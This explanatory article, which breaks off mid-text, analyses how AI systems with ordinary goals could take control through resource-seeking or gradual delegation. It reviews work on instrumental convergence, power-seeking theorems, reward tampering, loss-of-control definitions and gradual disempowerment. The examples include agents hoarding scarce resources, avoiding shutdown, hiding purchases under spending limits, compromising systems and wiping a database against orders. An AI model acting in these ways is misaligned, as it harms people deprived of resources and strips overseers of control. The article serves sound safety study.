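# Unintended AI takeover: how systems with ordinary goals could end up in control when resources are scarce

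## What an unintended takeover would be

In an unintended AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over resources and decisions, although no person chose this and no system had it as a final goal. Researchers have described two ways this could happen. In the first, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs or spending money) is working on an ordinary task and takes resources that help with it, even though others need them. In the second, people and institutions hand over decisions to AI systems one at a time until they can no longer take them back. Nobody has seen either process lead to a takeover, so the idea remains a hypothesis, with partial evidence for some of the steps.

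A hypothetical case shows both routes. A city's electric utility, short of supply in summer, has an AI agent schedule power at the lowest average cost per unit delivered. Engineers check every schedule in the first year. The schedules are good, so they check only a sample in the second year, and in the third they look only when an alarm sounds. Meanwhile, the agent keeps the average cost low by signing long contracts with data centres, which pay in advance and can shift their demand at a few minutes' notice. It also books more and more of the region's battery storage, since a larger reserve makes a costly shortfall less likely.

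Then a heatwave hits. Under the contracts, the data centres keep their supply and several residential districts lose power. Managers want to reverse this priority but find that the engineers who once scheduled by hand have left, the market trades faster than anyone can follow, and switching off the agent would black out the whole city. Nobody at the utility decided to put data centres before households, and the agent's only aim was cheap power.

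A single utility in this position would not amount to a takeover, because a neighbouring grid or a government could step in. If most utilities, banks and ministries were in the same position at about the same time, there might be nobody left to intervene.

### Power, resources and delegation

Following Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) defines power as whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives". Money is power in this sense, and so is command of computing or energy technology. This definition explains why an agent with a dull task might gather power. More money or electricity would help with almost any task, which makes them natural instrumental goals, meaning things an agent pursues because they help it reach something else. The thesis that very different final goals make the same instrumental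 goals useful is called instrumental convergence. It predicts power-seeking, which means gaining resources, permissions or protection from shutdown beyond what the assigned task needs.

One party can gain power without another losing it. Bales separates power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the capacity to make others do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains a good deal of power-to, and so do the patients. The trouble starts when a resource is scarce, meaning that one party's use of it leaves less for others. A resource is anything an agent can hold or use up in pursuit of a goal, such as land, energy, money or computing power. Battery storage in the utility's region was scarce, but advice on insulating roofs would not have been if the agent had offered any.

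Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss people might suffer. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means that they can no longer get what a decent life requires, and disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. In the heatwave, the agent doesn't actively dominate anyone, since it gives nobody orders. The households without electricity suffer a mild and local incapacitation. The managers and voters face something closer to disenfranchisement, because they can no longer change who gets electricity first.

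Bales reserves the word "takeover" for AI systems that actively seize power, and treats a world that has become too complex for people to steer as a separate problem. The term "unintended takeover" covers both, so defining it also requires the concept of delegation, which means giving an AI system the authority to decide or act, with or without later human review. People can delegate work without losing much control. For example, a utility keeps most of its control over the grid if it reads every schedule the AI system produces and can still run the grid by hand.

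Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all wrote about machines slipping out of human control before the technology existed. The modern argument that AI could take control by acquiring resources comes from Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), which argued that advanced systems of many designs would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, and from Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), which set out the instrumental convergence thesis. Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) shifted attention to a slower failure, in which society comes to run on systems that pursue measurable targets instead of what people care about. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extended this slower failure to whole institutions, and its title is now the usual name for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state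 as AI replaces human participation.

### Active and passive loss of control

Official documents mostly use the term "loss of control" and rarely "takeover". Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, distinguishes two kinds. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and oversight then lapses. The decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque to check, or people may trust the system so much that they stop checking its output, a form of automation bias. Competition can push a company or a government to delegate more than it would otherwise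 choose.

The report further divides the active kind by whether anyone designed or instructed the system to undermine control. Only the unintentional version, where nobody did, is relevant to an unintended takeover.

The delegation route corresponds well to passive loss of control, but the resource route corresponds only roughly to active loss, because an agent can gather a great deal without resisting anybody. The utility's agent bought storage with money it had permission to spend, and no manager had told it to stop. If it had hidden the purchases, or split them up to stay under a spending limit, this would have been active loss of control. So the resource route may look like good work at first and become active loss of control only when people object.

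Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two different risks. A survey of the terminology, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), includes a mixed form in which weaknesses accumulate until a trigger causes the loss of control. The heatwave is that kind of trigger, since people had been gradually losing control for three years before it gave them a reason to use it.

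Researchers have studied active loss of control much more than passive loss of control. The 2025 report noted that passive scenarios had received particularly little study, and its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), covers only the active kind in its chapter on loss of control and mentions the passive kind in a footnote. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 experimental studies and also excludes passive and delegated routes. Its verdict of "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability, therefore does not apply to the delegation route. Evidence on that route is thin mostly because few researchers have looked for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is broader, listing systems that undermine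 control, gradual systemic change, and a deliberate human decision to release highly autonomous agents.

### How much control, and for how long

Early writing on AI safety treated loss of control as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either crosses or does not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a shift since then towards intermediate and chronic forms, and notes that a chatbot getting round one of its own safeguards technically already counts as a loss-of-control event.

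Legal and official definitions of loss of control disagree about how hard it must be to regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 safety report required that there be no clear path to regaining control, and the 2026 edition requires that regaining it be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) tests the European and 2025 definitions on a real case, in which a coding system wiped a live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The case fits the European definition but not the 2025 report's, because control was easy to regain.

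Their own proposal is a scale with three degrees, set by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. The wiped database would probably sit here.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
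- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction.

To set the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, which they used as a proxy for severity. They put the line between deviation and the bounded degree at about $1.4 billion, a threshold they took from a United States government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios would cost around $30 billion, and four end in extinction.

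Measuring outcomes by economic damage works for catastrophes but much less well for an unintended takeover. Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity, so their chart can't show an outcome that is permanent but does little economic damage. They also put human disempowerment out of scope because it is too uncertain to estimate in dollars. Yet an economy under AI control could grow every year while people lost their say in it, and that loss would hardly register as economic damage.

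### Control as setting and reaching goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (July 2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues approach the problem from the human side. They argue that writers on the subject rarely define control before they discuss losing it. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Someone who wants the sun to rise, for example, does not control the sunrise. Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set their goals and reset them later. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Their range of possible responses has to match the range of disturbances they face, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. And the goals of the parts, including any AI systems, have to fit the goals of the whole.

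Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, a court flooded with fabricated evidence can no longer do its job, even though no machine runs it. People can also have control without directly commanding AI systems, as a shepherd can steer a flock without steering each sheep. Finally, control is relative to who has it and at what level. In the heatwave, the utility still reaches its goal of cheap power, but the households no longer reach theirs, and the managers can no longer set a new goal.

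Chin and colleagues define loss of control broadly. They accept that it has existed for a long time in their sense and does not require anything close to superhuman AI, and their examples include cases as minor as an airline chatbot that granted discounts against company policy. Their definition is too broad to identify a takeover by itself, but it provides a good test for one half of a takeover, which is whether people can still choose a different goal and achieve it. The other half is that AI systems must end up with the control that people lost.

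### Three things it is not

In a planned AI revolt, the system seeks control over people, either as its goal or as part of its plan from early on. An agent in an unintended takeover may also plan carefully, but its plans are aimed at completing its task. The distinction becomes less clear once an agent works out that people are the main obstacle to the task, and some of the evidence about present systems comes from cases close to this.

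When people use AI to stage a coup, the takeover is intended. Bales treats this case separately because one group uses AI to disempower everyone else. A takeover is also intended when a person deliberately hands control to an AI system, out of malice or from a belief that machines ought to succeed us. Preventing a coup also calls for different remedies than preventing an unintended takeover, including limits on people, and a perfectly obedient AI system would make a coup easier.

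Recoverable accidents are the hardest to distinguish from a takeover, because they can look exactly like the early stages of one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a United Nations brief from September 2026, examines agents under test at OpenAI that compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, with no human directing the individual steps. People stopped the agents, so this was not a takeover, but the panel adds that stopping them does not show people will keep control of more capable agents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole response framework on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Permanence alone does not make an incident a takeover, however. As the 2025 safety report points out, computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades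 and the internet still works.

### What each route needs

The 2026 safety report names three conditions for active loss of control: sufficient capability, a harmful propensity (what a system tends to do when it has a choice), and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. Its examples of critical environments include energy grids. In February 2026, the report judged that capabilities were not sufficient. By September, the United Nations panel said in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had occurred together in a real system, though at a scale people could handle.

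A takeover asks for more than this. Combining these conditions with the claims about goals and resources that Bales lists, the resource route needs all of the following:

1. Some agents pursue goals over long stretches and choose their own steps.
2. More of a resource goes on being useful to them, either because a goal is open-ended or because there are very many agents with modest goals.
3. The resource is scarce enough that people end up without what they need.
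4. The agents have a propensity to go after it, by purchase or otherwise, further than anyone meant them to.
5. They have the capability, access and permissions to get it, and to keep it when people object.
6. The loss reaches well beyond one firm or one grid, and people cannot reverse it at a price they could bear.

The second condition is probably the weakest. Bales expects systems with narrow goals to have modest needs, and doubts that AI systems will seek power insatiably. A cost target for a single grid is open-ended in that cheaper is always better, but it gives the agent no reason to seek control of the rest of the economy. Many such agents together might deprive people of resources without aiming to. Bales raises that possibility in footnotes but leaves it for another paper, so the scenario most relevant to an unintended takeover has the least theory behind it.

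The delegation route has a different list:

1. Institutions delegate decisions that govern important resources.
2. Review stops working, because the decisions outrun it, because people trust the system, or because rivals who skip review get ahead.
3. The means of doing without the system decay: staff leave, skills fade, older equipment goes for scrap.
4. The system's decisions drift away from what people would choose, and people cannot reset its goal.
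5. All this happens across many institutions at once, including the regulators and courts that would normally correct the others.

An unintended takeover does not require deception, long-range planning or even much intelligence from the AI system, so evidence that present systems are too weak to seize control does not count against it. Chin and colleagues would say people had lost control in the fourth step as soon as they could not reset the goal, even if they still liked the results. The third and fifth conditions are the most doubtful. Firms often drop software they dislike, and a utility whose staff no longer know how to schedule power can hire someone who does, as long as such people still exist.

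## Why an agent with an ordinary goal might take resources others need

An agent whose goal has nothing to do with power will still have a use for money, energy and computing power, and it may keep acquiring them after other people begin to run short. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for this informally, and later authors turned parts of the argument into theorems. Each theorem holds only under assumptions that ordinary AI systems meet partly or not at all. Whether an agent would take resources others need also depends heavily on how much it can use for its goal before getting more stops being worthwhile.

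### The argument in words

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against getting these by breaking into computers or robbing banks. In general form, the argument runs as follows:

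1. An agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Most goals take physical and computational resources to achieve, and more resources usually allow a better result.
3. Acquiring resources therefore becomes a subgoal for agents with very different final goals.
4. The agent acts on this subgoal unless something in its goal or its circumstances counts against it.
5. If others already hold the resources, the agent gets them by whatever means serves its goal best, which could be trade but could also be manipulation, theft or violence.

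An agent also has reason to acquire resources quickly, because it can then use them for longer and keep them from rivals. Omohundro also expects such agents to use resources very efficiently. If an agent's task were fixed, this efficiency would leave more for people, but a chess robot that can always play another game would use what it saved to play more games.

Bostrom's 2012 paper generalised the argument into the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the thesis combines two claims. The first is that certain means, such as resources, would make success more likely for a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because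 he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad finds no good argument for that.

An unintended takeover does not require each agent to go this far, since a great many agents could together leave people short if each went only somewhat too far. But we would then need to explain why they would all go too far in the same direction, and why the total would exceed what people can spare.

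*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a careful informal version of the argument, in six premises about the years to 2070. The first is that it will become feasible to build AI systems that plan skilfully and understand how power works, and the second is that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered, and the sixth is that this outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

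In this argument, instrumental convergence links flawed goals to power-seeking. Carlsmith applies it only to systems that plan with an understanding of power and whose goals are already flawed. In his example, a system running an electrical grid sends electricity to town A and leaves town B dark during certain storms. The system is doing harm its designers did not intend, but it isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to plan its deliveries, or resisted efforts to take it off the grid. The utility's agent in the heatwave falls somewhere between these cases, since it built up contracts and storage but did not resist anyone.

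Most people don't spend their lives seeking power, even though they can plan and understand its uses, which might suggest that AI agents wouldn't either. Carlsmith replies that people hold back because power is hard to get. Few try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, an agent's restraint may last only as long as power is hard for it to get. Carlsmith also allows that training might produce planners that never consider plans involving power, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they can see. He thinks this would be hard to achieve in a system that understands how power could help it reach its goal, but he treats this as an empirical question.

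### Indifference to what others need

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts the resource argument into a mathematical model. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. Some actions require resources and some produce them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds these values up, and follows the strategy with the highest total. It is "indifferent" to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

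Suppose the agent can extract resources from such a region and eventually recover what it used to do so, as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Suppose also that these resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from the region. The agent would gain nothing by leaving the region alone, because all the region's states are equally good to it, and it would lose the improvement elsewhere.

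An agent that cares a little about the region still extracts its resources whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds Δu, the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. For example, if the utility penalizes its agent by at most 5 points for harm to a residential district, and diverting the district's supply would improve the rest of the schedule by 8 points, the agent diverts the supply.

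Their toy example, the Bit Universe, shows how thorough such an agent can be. Each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and makes the bit permanently unusable, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting more than others. If a region counts for nothing and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If the region does count, the agent burns its bits or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. Anyone living there who preferred another pattern would lose it either way.

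Several critics have argued that capable agents would gain more by trading with people than by fighting them, and so would behave decently. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent trades, but only while trade yields more than force would. This argument therefore depends on a rough balance of power, and fails if the agent is much stronger than humanity as a whole. They answer the suggestion that agents would leave the Earth alone because resources in space are so plentiful by noting that an agent can use both. Anyone claiming that it would spare the Earth would have to show that stripping the biosphere takes more resources than it yields, even though each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day.

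These replies concern agents far more capable than any now in operation. A weaker agent would probably find trade easier than force, but when resources are scarce, people who cannot match an agent's bid may still lose them through lawful trade. The utility's agent, for example, paid for every battery it booked, and the households still went without power.

The model makes the strong assumptions that its agent can work out the best strategy for the whole universe and is not part of the environment it acts on. Other agents appear only as predictable features of a region, so none of them bargains or changes strategy in ways the agent fails to foresee. The agent must also gain at least as many resources as it uses to take them, which is less likely when it faces guards, fines or angry regulators. The model still shows that people aren't protected just because an agent's goal doesn't mention them.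 If their resources are useful and easy to take, the agent will take them unless it has a specific reason not to.

### Counting the goals that favour more options

The Bit Universe has one particular goal built into it, whereas *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens across all possible goals. The paper uses Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

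Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it is after from there, whatever that turns out to be:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy collects starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over a range of possible reward functions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in either one. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in the room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

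The main theorems are based on counting the ways to rearrange rewards among states, so they don't depend on a particular range of rewards. Suppose the agent can end up in the shutdown state or in either of the two states in the room. Any three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. The share that favours shutdown shrinks as the number of possible end states grows. In the video game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal not to die immediately, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

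This supports the idea that agents with many different goals would keep their options open and avoid being switched off. It gives much less support to the idea that they would take resources from others. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", and they acknowledge that they don't yet have a formal account of when power-seeking, as they define it, disempowers anyone else. Counting the goals that favor keeping options open also doesn't show how much each one benefits. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that can settle in any of n states has a power of n/(n + 1). Going from one state to two adds about 0.17, while going from 99 to 100 adds about 0.0001. The hundredth state improves the result only if it has the highest reward, which is true for about one reward function in 100,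 so few goals would justify much effort to get it.

Thorstad doubts that the counting is any guide to real agents. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either developers can neutralise the danger by offering agents Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are all much alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide. He also objects that nobody draws an agent's values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but a decent person's helpfulness isn't a matter of luck.

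Turner and colleagues partly concede this second point. Their result describes what to expect of an arbitrary reward function, and they note that designers usually try to specify a good one. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds narrower tendencies than Bostrom claimed even when desires are random, including a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow adds that disempowering people might itself close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

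The theorems also cover optimal policies, whereas developers deploy learned ones, which are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues reply that researchers are working to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones, and expect their main conclusions to carry over. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a weaker claim about their own model, that a system which roughly maximises its goal would strip a region of resources if it could figure out how.

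Carlsmith gives a more concrete reply, citing an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The agents were rewarded only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders. The hiders still learned to grab blocks and lock them in place as barricades, and the seekers learned to climb over with ramps. The hiders then learned to take the ramps before the seekers could reach them. They had no use for the ramps themselves and took them only because the seekers needed them. As Carlsmith points out, nobody was trying to train this behaviour away, and the room was very simple. The experiment shows that learned policies can take resources for instrumental reasons. Finding out how often a modern agent would do so after developers have trained it to respect limits would require tests on such agents.

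### An agent that always has a use for more energy

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a more extreme conclusion from a different starting point. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions, observes rewards, and learns which actions bring more reward. They argue that if people send an advanced agent of this kind a large reward when the world is in a state they like, no observation can settle whether the goal is that state of the world or the reward signal itself.

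The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an article on the paper, gives the example of an agent that receives reward when its camera detects a smiling person. To test whether the reward depends on what the camera detects rather than on people being happy, the agent might glue a photograph of a smiling person to the camera. If the reward keeps coming, the agent has found a far more dependable source than making people happy. It would then try to protect this arrangement, including from anyone who might remove the photograph.

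However well the agent has protected its camera, some small risk remains, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce it. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers list asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the dangers to guard against. They conclude that people would compete with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth and would lose, leaving no energy for growing food.

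The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent must plan to maximise its reward over a very long future, and it must be capable enough to win a contest with humanity. It must also be able to think of the same explanations for its rewards that people can, and to act on the physical mechanism that delivers those rewards. If any of these assumptions is false, the argument may fail. The paper discusses agents that plan only for the short term, imitate people or avoid risk, though it raises concerns about each approach. An earlier paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), describes an idealised agent that, given one further assumption, eventually learns that nothing it does in the outside world affects its reward. It then has no incentive to go after the world's energy.

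Critics also object that trained models aren't reward maximisers. Developers use reward to adjust a model during training, but the finished model does not necessarily have reward as its goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this distinction and concludes that anyone who argues from incentives must first show which goal the deployed system follows. This is a serious problem for the claim that an agent would guard its camera for ever.

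This is less of a problem for the general argument about resources, because training could instil some other unintended goal. Carlsmith imagines a system that learns to solve mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It might learn to look for green arrows, and nobody would notice until it was given a maze with the arrow somewhere else. A system with a goal like that would have a use for resources, just as a reward maximiser would, provided it makes plans.

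Thorstad thinks mistakes this crude are unlikely in models trained on most of what people have written. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sound moral reasons. But Carlsmith had already argued that getting an AI system to understand what people want is easier than getting it to pursue what they want. One answer in a chat is also weak evidence about what a model would do as an agent, many steps into a task and short of computing power.

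### How much is enough

The most natural objection to these arguments is that ordinary goals are limited. A system that has to finish a report or keep a hospital's lights on needs some energy, but any more is useless to it. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the general argument establishes only that if an agent gains new options with no downside and keeps all its old ones, the best result it can achieve cannot get worse, since it can always ignore the new options. The result need not improve. Acquiring something in the real world also has downsides, because it takes time, changes the surroundings and may provoke other people to respond.

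A small calculation shows how much turns on those costs. Suppose an agent's chance of completing its task is 1 − e^(−E) when it uses E units of energy. With no energy the chance is zero, one unit raises it to 63%, and each further unit adds less than the one before. Suppose each unit also costs the agent c, measured on the same scale, so that c = 0.01 means a unit costs as much as a one-point drop in the percentage chance of success. The agent then maximises

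1 − e^(−E) − cE.

A little more energy is worth having as long as the benefit it adds, e^(−E), exceeds c. The best amount is therefore E = ln(1/c), at which point the chance of success is 1 − c. Compare this with an agent whose goal has no ceiling, for which each unit of energy is always worth 0.05:

| Cost per unit, c | Energy used by the agent with a task to complete | Its chance of success | Energy used by the agent with no ceiling |
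|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 units | 90% | none |
| 0.01 | 4.6 units | 99% | all there is |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 units | 99.99% | all there is |
| 0 | no limit | approaches 100% | all there is |

The objection from limited goals is largely right about an agent with a task to complete. If the value it gives up to get each unit of energy falls a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, the agent only doubles the amount it uses. An agent whose goal has no upper limit takes nothing until a unit is worth more than what it gives up to get it, and then takes everything. The Bit Universe is an example of the second case, because every extra 1 counts as much as the last.

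However, the difference disappears when taking more resources has no downside for the agent. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe has a limited goal in one sense, since the chance of keeping its camera safe can't exceed 100%. It still uses all the energy because it loses nothing by taking more. While people can fight back, seizing energy puts the camera at risk, which gives the agent a reason to hold back. That risk falls towards zero only if the agent is much stronger than everyone else, so the conclusion depends on overwhelming capability as well as on the goal.

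Another weakness of the objection is that c measures only the agent's own cost, which may be far below the harm to everyone else. Suppose each unit of energy costs the agent 0.01 and does 0.05 worth of harm to its neighbours. If the agent had to count both, it would stop at ln(1/0.06), or about 2.8 units, but it actually takes 4.6. Omohundro's proposed remedies, cooperative goals and a legal system with real enforcement, can both be read as ways of raising c until it reflects the harm to others.

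The number of agents also matters. A million agents that each stop at 4.6 units of energy would together use 4.6 million units. If the region produces only 4 million, people go short even though every agent limits its use. Rising prices would make each agent use less, but people would face the same prices, and who gets the energy would depend on who can pay.

Developers could instead give an agent a target and have it stop there. In the example, an agent told to bring its risk of failure down to 1 in 10,000 needs 9.2 units and has no use for more, even if energy is free. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that such a target is not automatically safe, because the agent could meet it by building a more powerful agent with no such limit. Still, a target removes the standing reason to take more that comes with an instruction to do as well as possible.

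When resources are scarce, the goals to worry about are those an agent can always advance by acquiring more. Maximising profit, output or the number of customers served has no upper limit. Making a blackout as unlikely as possible has a limit of zero risk, but an agent can keep getting closer to it without ever reaching it, and will do so if storage is cheap for it and someone else bears the cost. The utility would have been much safer asking for a risk below 1 in 10,000 this summer, within a fixed budget and with household supply guaranteed. That instruction is just as ordinary, and it would give the agent little reason to book the rest of the region's batteries.

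## How step-by-step delegation could end human control

People could lose control of the economy, the state and public life even if every AI system did what its operators asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case for this. Large institutions serve people partly because people push them to, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions' dependence on people matters more, though it is less visible. No economy, state or culture has ever been able to run without people. Even without elections, a government that let its workers starve would soon run short of revenue and soldiers.

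Their argument goes as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they depend on human work, thinking and consent.
3. AI systems that do the work better or more cheaply remove this dependence, and competition punishes institutions that keep people involved anyway.
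4. Where an institution already rewards things that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Economies, states and cultures influence one another, so when people lose influence over one, they find it harder to defend their influence over the others.
6. If people lose influence over all of them together, they can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, possibly for good.

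This argument doesn't require an agent that seeks power, so doubts about instrumental convergence don't weaken it. But it holds only if AI systems replace people in nearly every role that gives humans leverage, because workers who remained indispensable could still bargain. The second step is also a historical claim that could be wrong, since institutions may serve people mainly because of laws and habits that would survive even if nobody needed human labour.

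### An economy that needs fewer people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. People are therefore both the main buyers and the main suppliers. Someone in a rich city can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by providing it, and the buyer earns money from other useful work. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

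Each step of delegation can pay for itself. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also face minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules when they hire people, but few comparable requirements when they use AI. Expectations alone can speed up delegation. If firms and students expect machines to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machines necessary.

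Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or public payments, but AI systems make most of the economic decisions and more and more economic activity serves the AI systems' own operations. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. People could easily miss relative disempowerment, because output and perhaps incomes would keep rising.

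The careers organisation 80,000 Hours acknowledges in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* that some versions of this outcome could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems managing a flourishing society. But it worries that people might hand over control unintentionally, in a way few of them would endorse.

### What it costs to keep human sign-off

A simple calculation shows how competition could spread delegation even if most firms would rather avoid it. Suppose that some firms in a market have a person approve every important decision, and others have dropped this sign-off. The firms without sign-off start with 10% of the market and grow 5% a year faster than the rest, because they act sooner and employ fewer reviewers. The ratio of their sales to everyone else's starts at 1 to 9 and is 1.05 times larger each year. They reach half the market when the ratio has grown ninefold:

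1.05^t = 9, so t = ln 9 / ln 1.05 ≈ 45 years.

If they grow 20% a year faster, they reach half the market in about 12 years. In either case, going from half to 90% takes the same time again.

The cautious firms can keep growing while their share falls. If they grow by 2% a year, they will be about 2.4 times their original size after 45 years, even though their share has dropped from 90% to 50%. Customers who want a human decision can still find one, and the owners may see no reason to change.

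This is no longer true if every firm needs an input that is in fixed supply. Suppose that all the firms draw on a grid with a fixed output, and that each uses electricity in proportion to its size. The firms without sign-off can then grow only by taking electricity from the others:

| Growth advantage of firms without sign-off | Years to reach half the market | Electricity the other firms lose in the first year | Electricity they lose per year at the halfway point |
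|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 221 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 45 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 12 | 2.0% | 9.1% |

The cautious firms lose least at first, when they still have most of the market and could most easily get the rules changed. By the time the loss is obvious, their rivals have grown just as large.

Growth in the electricity supply delays the decline in what cautious firms receive. If the grid's output rises by 2% a year and the firms without sign-off have a 5% advantage, the cautious firms get more electricity each year until their rivals hold 40% of the market, and less each year after that. Reaching 40% takes about 37 years. With a 20% advantage, the extra output only just offsets the cautious firms' loss of market share in the first year, and they get less electricity every year after that.

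The example leaves out imitation, which would speed up the change, and accidents, which could reverse it. If an accident halved the business of the firms without sign-off every 14 years, it would cancel a 5% advantage. Cancelling a 20% advantage would require such an accident about every four years. Accidents have this effect only if the firms that cause them bear the losses. Sienicki and Sienicki note that competition does not always make things less safe, since liability and the commercial value of reliability can change what is profitable. A rule requiring sign-off from every firm would remove the advantage, but it would not bind competitors in other countries.

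### States that can do without taxpayers

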